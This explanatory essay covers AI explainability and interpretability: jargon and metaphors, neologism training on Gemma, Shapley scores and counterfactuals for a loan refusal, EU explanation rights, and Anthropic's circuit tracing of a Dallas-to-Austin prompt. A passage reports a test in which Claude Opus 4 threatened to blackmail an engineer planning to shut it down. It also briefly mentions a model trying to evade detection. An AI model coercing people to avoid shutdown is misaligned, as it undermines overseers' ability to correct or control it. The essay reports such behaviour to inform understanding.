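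There are at least two ways to reconcile these findings. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, whereas the companion video presented a different idea of what the technology is for, so perhaps such ideas influence people and individual verbs mostly don't. Or verbs may change beliefs about machine minds, which Hou and colleagues did not ask about. They also tested only one reading session, and they accept that years of headlines about AI "thinking" could have a larger effect. None of the three experiments was designed to test whether metaphors help people understand how a model works, which is the main argument for using them.

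A writer can keep a metaphor and mark its limits. Astral Codex Ten says that an AI in training will "try" to "evade" a certain detection method, then explains in one sentence that it uses quotation marks because the process is more like connections in a brain rearranging themselves. But the quotation marks accumulate, and when the post discusses emotions, it puts a separate pair around each word in asking whether an AI "was" "feeling" "happy".

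### New names for the field

Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability", and some AI safety researchers now want other names. In one online debate, a researcher who had become doubtful about the field proposed "prosaic interpretability" for work that looks for general facts about how language models behave, such as the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. Another researcher found the name confusing because the examples had little to do with a model's insides, and suggested "LLM behavioural science", "science of evals" or "model psychology", but did not like any of them much. Another suggestion was "empirical interpretability", which its proposer hoped would carry few unwanted associations. The first researcher conceded that the examples had little to do with a model's insides, but still wanted to keep "interpretability" because the long-term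 aims were similar.

The objection was a good one, and it also matters outside the field. A study of behaviour can show that a hiring model rejects people from certain postcodes, but not which internal parts are responsible. If studies of behaviour and studies of internal parts had clearly different names, the public could more easily tell what each had established.

The proposed names would not help the public much. Most people understand "prosaic" to mean dull, and "evals" is researchers' slang for tests. "Model psychology" is the easiest to grasp, but only because it uses another metaphor, which suggests that models have minds. Renaming the field would also leave the terms "activation", "feature" and "circuit" unchanged, and names change meaning over time, as "mechanistic" did.

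### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, the Google DeepMind researchers Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want more than better names for existing ideas. They assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that each has some that the other lacks. They expect even concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection.

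Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use the "sentiment neuron" as an example. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activation matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. People who hear the name will assume that the unit tracks what humans mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues think that what it tracks probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. They would label it sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it is a machine concept that only partly overlaps with the human one.

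Games provide better evidence that machines can have concepts of their own. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and people still do not understand the general idea behind the move. In chess, other researchers extracted unfamiliar strategies from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. People can therefore learn some machine concepts, although these four were among the best players in the world.

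To put new words into practice, the researchers add them to a language model's vocabulary. They create a new token $w$ and give it an embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers that the model looks up for it, which starts out either random or copied from an existing word. They then write prompts that use the new word in otherwise ordinary sentences, and pair each prompt with a response they want and one they don't. Training adjusts the new embedding and nothing else:

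$$E_w^{*} = \arg\min_{E_w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(E_w)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $E_w^{*}$ is the finished embedding. The loss $\ell_i$ for each example generally falls as the wanted response becomes more likely relative to the unwanted one. The new word comes to mean whatever produces the wanted responses. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, training would change only 768 numbers. Because the weights stay fixed, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

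In the first test, the researchers used English prompts to tell Gemma, a language model from Google, to "ensure" that an answer had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Its answers never kept to these limits. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more did.

The second example concerned variety in the model's answers. Gemma had to guess the one correct number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within ten tries 69% of the time, since $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 0.69$. But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of success was only about 20%, close to the 2 in 9 chance that the correct number was one of those two. A new word trained to mean "different from your last answer" made the guesses much more varied and greatly improved Gemma's chance of success.

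Both of these words express a human concept to a model. Only one experiment tried the reverse, creating a word for a concept of the model's own. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores, to capture what the model rates as good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, so the word captured part of how Gemma rates responses.

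Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that using longer descriptions in existing English instead of new words would often be too cumbersome, though they accept that such descriptions may always be possible. People who had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time would struggle to communicate, and they could not build words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), lets us check how much is lost when a description replaces a new word. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. A second model condensed its replies into a description, which the researchers put into prompts in place of the new word. They also tried single synonyms the model had offered. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches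 the examples used in training.

| Kind of answer | New word | English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single English words did badly, but descriptions came close to the new words. Most of the remaining difference comes from the row for "like". Without that row, descriptions average 92% and new words 90%. English can express the concept as "use the word 'like' a lot", but the model's replies didn't convey it.

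All seven concepts already had English names, since the researchers created the training examples by asking another model, in English, for short answers, flattery and so on. This is a deeper problem with using the results to show that English falls short. A harder case was answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state that criterion but would struggle to describe what such answers look like. The new word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead.

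The best support for the original premise came from an informal experiment in the same paper. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to a person, but adding it to prompts cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the trained word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

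For the public, though, a trained word is harder to use than jargon. Its meaning is stored in a list of numbers, so people can discover it only by trying prompts or asking the model, whereas they can look up "activation" in a dictionary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. New labels could also impress readers without informing them, as the made-up "dryholysis" did in the jargon experiments. An ordinary English phrase, "the model's rough counterpart of sentiment", gives the same useful warning as sentiment$_M$.

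### What "black box" can hide

Most people have already heard the term "black box", but Nelson argues that such language conflates different kinds of ignorance. She calls the result "algorithmic agnotology", after "agnotology", the historian Robert Proctor's word for the strategic production of ignorance. In her abstract for an April 2026 lecture, in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she distinguishes what people could know with more research from what is inherently unknowable. She argues that AI companies blur the two and so present "strategic opacity as technical inevitability". The abstract of an earlier version, in Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), also includes the charge that they practice "selective transparency".

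The distinction matters because "It's a black box" can be used to answer three different questions about a language model. The first is why the program picked one of two equally likely next words, which is a matter of chance. The second is why the model made those two words likely, which researchers may not know yet but could find out. The third is how often the model gave false answers in its developer's own tests, which the developer knows and may not have published.

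Journalists can also confuse the current limits of research with permanent ones. VandeHei writes, correctly, that nobody can fully explain what happens inside a model when it produces a specific answer. A few lines later, he compares models to the human brain and calls it "impossible" to fully understand something with limitless inputs that "randomly decides its output".

Nelson blames business decisions for AI's opacity. In *Field Theory* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, she writes that opacity is "not necessarily intrinsic to the tools themselves" and that companies profit from it. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of a US health insurance company that knew how often appeals overturned its system's decisions and that fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The company could have published both figures without revealing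 any code. In March 2026, a Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose particular categories of documents, but not the source code.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a related complaint about press coverage of a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer. The test's designers had given the model emails saying that the engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. Readers could learn this without access to the model's internals, but news outlets treated the threat as a sign of mysterious inner workings.

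However, some of the opacity is real. Lindsey and colleagues had full access to the model they studied, which their own company built, but most of the prompts they tried yielded no satisfying insight. Showing that companies benefit from the confusion is also easier than showing that they intend it. Nelson's "not necessarily" is consistent with both points, and she finds the metaphor useful herself. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), she warned that AI would give government "bigger, denser black boxes", meaning processes that the public cannot hold to account.

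The ISO/IEC draft's distinction between closed and opaque systems would remove much of the confusion. The insurer's appeal figures were closed, while the inner workings of a large language model are opaque even to the people who built it.

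## Explaining a decision by its inputs

A single decision can be explained without looking inside the model. If a bank's software refuses a loan, anyone who can run the software can change the figures on the application and see whether the answer changes. The best-known methods of explainable AI work roughly like this. Many need no access to weights or activations, and they describe the decision in terms the applicant already understands, such as "income" and "debt".

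### Input scores

Input scores, which researchers call feature attributions, measure how much each input contributed to one output. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% of the researchers and practitioners had used them, more than any other kind of explanation.

Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for each €100 of monthly income, takes off 3 points for each €100 of monthly debt repayments, and adds 4 points for each year in their current job. It lends to anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant earns €2,200 a month, repays €700 and has been in her job for six years. She gets 44 − 21 + 24 = 47 points, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns €2,500, repays €400 and has been in the job for five years, and so gets 50 − 12 + 20 = 58 points. Input scores divide the 11-point gap between her and the average applicant among income, repayments and years in the job.

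A popular way of dividing it comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally, and a software package called SHAP applies the same formula to models. It starts with the average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's figures one at a time. Each swap moves the total, and the size of the move can depend on which figures have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. The score for input $i$ is

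$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ joins $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

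Three inputs have six possible orders. If the applicant's repayments go in first, the total falls from 58 to 49. If her income goes in first, the total falls to 52, and her repayments then bring it down to 43. Her repayments lower the total by 9 points in all six orders, because the bank adds up the points. In a linear model like this one, each input score is the points per unit multiplied by the difference from the average.

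| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,200 | €2,500 | 2 × (22 − 25) | −6 |
| Monthly repayments | €700 | €400 | −3 × (7 − 4) | −9 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 5 | 4 × (6 − 5) | +4 |

Shapley scores always add up to the whole gap, which here is −11. The formula also gives zero to an input that never changes the output, and equal scores to inputs that always have equal effects. Shapley proved that only this formula meets these three conditions and one further technical one. The exact calculation is slow for models with many inputs because the number of combinations doubles with each added input, from $2^3 = 8$ for three inputs to more than a billion for thirty. For these models, programs often estimate the scores from a sample of combinations.

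### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), with European data protection law in mind. If $x$ is the application and $f$ is the bank's scoring rule, the method looks for the altered application $x'$ that solves

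$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq 50$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two applications are. The applicant was three points short. Repaying €100 less a month would have made up the difference, and so would earning €150 more or having nine more months in her job. The bank could therefore write, "You would have got the loan if your monthly repayments had been €600 instead of €700." Whether this is the smallest change depends on $d$, because someone has to decide how €100 of debt compares with nine months of work. Some programs avoid the choice by offering several counterfactuals.

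The applicant can do different things with the two explanations. The input scores show her that her repayments counted against her most, which gives her a reason to check that figure. If the €700 included a €100 instalment on a loan she had already paid off, she could ask the bank to correct it. But she cannot tell from a score of −9 how close she was to approval. She might think she had to cut her repayments to the average of €400, when €600 would have been enough.

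The counterfactual gives her that target, and she needs no mathematics to use it. But it does not mention her below-average income. If the bank also took off points for her postcode, the sentence about repayments could still be true, and she would have no reason to suspect discrimination. A full list of input scores would include the postcode. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also be perfectly faithful but useless if it concerns something the person cannot change, such as age. Advice to earn €150 more can fail as well, because moving to a better-paid job would set her years in the job back to zero.

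### One refusal, several sets of scores

The applicant's scores depend on whom the bank compares her with. Suppose it uses the average successful applicant, who earns €2,600, repays €300 and has seven years in the job. Her scores become −8 for income, −12 for repayments and −4 for years in the job. Her six years in the job counted in her favour before and now count against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both sets of scores are correct. The first explains why she scored less than the typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored less than the people who got loans. If the bank's letter listed only the scores, she would not know which comparison it had used.

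Methods can also disagree when they use the same comparison. Suppose the bank takes off 6 more points if an applicant both earns less than €2,300 and repays more than €600. The applicant now has 41 points, 17 below the average of 58. Shapley's formula splits the extra penalty equally between income and repayments, giving −9 for income, −12 for repayments and +4 for years in the job. A simpler method resets one input at a time to its average and records the difference. It gives −12, −15 and +4, because resetting either income or repayments removes the whole penalty. These scores add up to −23, although the applicant is only 17 points below the average.

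The source of the disagreement is easy to see with three inputs, but much harder to see with hundreds of inputs and a neural network. LIME, another popular method, makes altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. The user has to choose how similar the copies should be to the original, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has spelled out what this setting should control. Between them, the people in their survey had used 16 techniques for scoring inputs alone. When asked about difficulties with explanation methods in general, 24% said they had not known which to choose, and 26% said they had not known how to set the parameters.

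The −9 for repayments describes what the bank's rule did with a number, and is not evidence that debt would cause this applicant to default. Some versions of Shapley's method even give scores to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose the form also asks about car ownership, which earns no points, and people without cars earn €200 a month less than average. Some programs fill in each missing input with what is typical of people who share the known ones. If the only known input is that the applicant has no car, such a program fills in a lower income, which takes 4 points off the total. Once her actual income is included, the car makes no difference. The car comes before income in half of the possible orders, so its score is half of −4, or −2. The applicant could easily conclude, wrongly, that the bank penalises people without cars.

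### Heat maps and scrambled weights

When the input is a photograph, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, also called a heat map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys the model's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal.

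Some maps changed as the researchers scrambled the model's upper layers, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed and still outlined the object in the photo. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning from data. A map that outlines a bird seems plausible because people also look at the bird, but these maps would have looked almost the same for a model that could no longer recognise one.

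Passing this test does not establish that a map is faithful. Other tests alter the pixels that a map marks as important, or retrain the model without them, and a method can pass one test and fail another, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note. Even when read correctly, a faithful map can leave out what its reader needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map does not help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

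### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read, instead of explaining black boxes, when a decision can seriously harm someone. Her main objection to explanations is that they must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original.

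This objection works well against explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one, but less well against a counterfactual, which concerns one case and can be exactly right about it. Even so, the postcode example shows that being right about one case may not be enough.

Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She compared it with a model that has only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could read its rules in a few seconds and object to one, for instance because it treats young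 men differently from young women.

The bank in the loan example already has such a model and could print its points table in the refusal letter. The applicant could then work out how many points she was short and what would have made up the difference. She would not need the input scores unless she wanted to compare herself with other people.

The usual reply is that for many tasks nobody knows how to build a readable model. A photograph may contain millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and no list of rules can hold a conversation. Rudin accepts at least part of this. The position paper she co-wrote with Moshkovitz prefers readable models "when feasible" but says that no known design makes large language models readable. For such models, the only methods available are often those that examine the finished system. As a compromise, some researchers build complex models that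 must make decisions using concepts people have named.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions such as loans, bail and benefits, where the inputs are usually a few dozen recorded facts. Anyone who wants to use a black box for these decisions should at least have to show that a readable model does worse.

### More methods than foundations

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have produced methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. They base this partly on the shortage of definitions in the papers they reviewed. Practitioners then choose among the methods with little guidance. In the survey, 53% had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

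They consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate, and explainability has nothing comparable. They view counterfactual explanations relatively favorably because the goal is precise enough for other researchers to check whether a method achieves it.

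The survey also contains some evidence in favour of explanation methods, since 44% of respondents said the methods had helped them significantly and another 32% said moderately. But the paper warns that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), one of the survey's lead researchers, recalls organising a 2023 workshop specifically on practical uses of explainable AI and receiving surprisingly few papers about any, his favourite being one on solar cell manufacturing.

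Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, wants researchers to name the decision that an explanation should improve and then measure whether it does. With two colleagues, she calculated that a perfectly rational decision-maker would gain nothing from input scores. A loan officer who wants to know whether someone will repay already has the application form, and the scores are calculated from that form and the model's prediction, so they contain no new information about repayment.

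Real loan officers are not perfectly rational, and the scores may help them notice that the model treats debt differently than they do. Hullman argues that researchers should check how much a method could help before they test it on people. The refused applicant, by contrast, knows her own finances but not the bank's rule, so even a crude explanation can tell her something new.

### What European law requires

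Only three of the 34 people in the survey gave compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations. In the European Union, however, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The main ruling on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

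The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract worth €10 a month to a woman whom the Court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency gave her nothing more.

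A Vienna court then had to decide what information the agency had to give her, and appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

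The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK's right to meaningful information entitled her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation was meant to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, which she could not do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

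The judges suggested that a company might satisfy the law with something close to a counterfactual explanation, by telling people how far different data would have led to a different result. They left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK. A sentence about repayments alone might not be enough, since the judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A bank would be safer if it combined a counterfactual with a plain list of the inputs and how each one affected the result.

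The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. Under the GDPR, the agency has to describe what it really did, including why its assessment for the phone company differed from the good score it sent to CK. The ISO/IEC draft, by contrast, accepts justifications that played no part in the decision.

Such an account is harder to check, and the Vienna court worried that companies could give false information. If a company objects that the details contain trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to show them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally let trade secrets override the right of access was therefore invalid in such cases. CK may never see everything she would need to check the explanation herself, but an independent regulator or court can see it.

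This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds another (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). When an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Wendehorst and Dorffner say in their legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), that lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In their view, it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, so a bank could not avoid it just by having an employee approve the software's recommendation.

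It is less clear when people can start using this right. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers to expect it from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general starting date remained August 2026. Formally, the right already applies, but only to "high-risk" systems, and the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. The amendment does not settle whether a refused applicant can use the right yet. The applicant could argue that the Act already lists credit scoring, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

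If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that doesn't significantly change its old software might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, which the July regulation did not change. A separate bill to amend the GDPR was before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

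### What people want explained

The law treats an explanation mainly as a way to contest a decision. The British citizens' juries described in the Royal Society's briefing wanted explanations for broader reasons. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Two juries of 18 people spent five days considering four uses of AI. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation.

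Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations made it easier to find and correct bias. A counterfactual serves the first purpose well. To find and correct bias, people need to know every input the model uses and usually also how it treats many applicants, which an explanation of one refusal cannot show. The juries did not consider loans, and their members were imagining these decisions rather than living with the results. CK was living with the result of a real decision, and also needed to know whether the agency's explanation was true.

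People may also want reasons that do not improve the decision by the system's own measure. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. The prediction might be accurate because the physics department treats women badly. Some students who learned this would enrol anyway, out of indignation, and others might complain to the university. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases like this, in which the measure leaves out something people care about.

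## Explaining a model by its internal parts

Input scores and counterfactuals work best when the inputs are few and each one means something, as on a loan form. They reveal less about a language model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Input scores would probably be highest for "capital" and "Dallas", but they would not show whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had only learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". To find out, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the input and the output.

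Turning a model's numbers into a readable sentence takes several steps, some of which require a person or another model to choose the words.

| Step | Result | Who chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Record the activations | Lists of numbers | Nobody |
| Split them into features | Patterns without names | Nobody |
| Name the features | A short label for each | A researcher or a language model |
| Trace influences between features | Arrows of different strengths | Nobody |
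| Prune the diagram | Fewer features and arrows | Nobody, but a researcher decides how much to cut |
| Merge similar features | One label for each group | A researcher or a language model |
| Intervene in the model | Changed activations and answers | Nobody |
| Report the result | A diagram, a summary, a headline | Researchers, their employer, journalists |

### Splitting activations into features

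Activations are hard to read partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this results from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of patterns, which are the features, and uses as few of them at a time as it can. A transcoder does something similar for one step of the model's computation, by taking what goes into the step and predicting what comes out. Barez and colleagues give the training objective for a transcoder, which is to make this quantity as small as possible:

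$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - (Wz + b)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the step's real output. From the step's input, the transcoder computes $z$, a list of every feature's strength, most of which are zero. $W$ contains each feature's pattern, and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. The part before the plus sign measures how badly the transcoder copies the output. The part after it adds up the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum counts. In a sparse autoencoder, $y$ is the original activation.

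Suppose the output is (3, 4) and $b$ is zero. The transcoder could use two features, with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), at strengths of 3 and 4. It could also use one feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) at a strength of 5. Both options reproduce the output exactly, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Training also tends to discard patterns that would be used only weakly. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, including a pattern at a strength of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05, while leaving it out adds an error of only $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

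The formula rewards accurate copies made from few parts and contains nothing about human concepts. Many features still match something recognisable, but the set of features depends partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Barez and colleagues recommend describing the features as one workable way to divide up the activations rather than as the true parts of the model.

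### Giving the features names

To name a feature, a researcher reads the passages of text in which it is most active and checks which words it makes more likely. In *Circuit Tracing*, the technical companion to Anthropic's study of the Dallas prompt, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe this as easiest in the early and late layers of the model. Early features often respond to particular words, while late ones often make particular words more likely and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label. The team sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

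Human labels can still be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they could check each feature against every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 came next in the sample texts, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Nobody can check a "Texas" feature against every possible sentence about Texas, so similar mistakes in other subjects would be harder to find.

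A label can also suggest a more general feature than the model has. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be, but each feature they found was active on only some. Similarly, a feature labeled "words starting with S" may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature already covers that word, and the label gives readers no reason to expect this exception.

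### From features to a diagram

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 30 million features in total. The transcoders replace the step in each layer that processes each position separately, but leave the attention step unchanged. The researchers trace influences in the resulting replacement model, not in Claude itself.

The substitute makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers add back the missing amounts and make the attention step do what it did in the original. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. Because the researchers forced this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

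With these adjustments, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target feature $t$ on this prompt. The target becomes active if the sum of the influences on it passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and the threshold is 4, neither is enough alone, but together they activate "say Austin".

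A diagram of all these influences is called an attribution graph. On average, about 235 features were active at each token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a prompt of ten tokens would have more than 2,000 active features. There can be millions of connections between them. A program therefore removes the features and arrows that matter least to the output. The standard settings typically remove nine features out of ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Removing more features loses more of the explanation. In one example, a diagram with 236 features and other elements had a completeness score of 0.87, while a version with 27 scored 0.58. The score measures how much of the important influence comes from features rather than from unexplained errors or discarded parts.

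Even a pruned diagram often has hundreds of elements, so researchers merge similar features under one label. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. The researchers treated the three as one because the model only had to complete an acronym, and only the first letter of "digital" mattered for that. With a different prompt, they might have needed to keep the features separate. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed.

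### How the model reached "Austin"

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features into groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The main route through their diagram has two branches. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both branches lead to "say Austin", and both also directly make the answer "Austin" more likely. The diagram also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route, because some connections run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas".

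The simple labels don't show that the researchers had to use some judgement in choosing them. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to texts about law and government in Texas. Neither subject has much to do with the question, but the researchers decided that the connection with Texas was what mattered here. They also found a feature that made "Austin" less likely just where it was the likely next word. They suspect that such features moderate the model's confidence, but they are not sure.

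The description so far is of the substitute, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

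Their most persuasive test replaced one state with another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital, so the Texas step must have contributed to the answer. The test does not measure how much the direct link contributes without intervention. Similar swaps with places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

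Changes in the model's answers are better evidence for the diagram than changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some of the effects up to that layer match the diagram automatically. They acknowledge this and give most weight to the answers. They also typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

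People without training can see why the Sacramento result counts against pure memorisation, even if they don't know what a feature is. The experiment works like a counterfactual explanation, except that researchers change the inside of the model instead of the input. Checking the result is much harder. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because the company does not publish Claude's weights.

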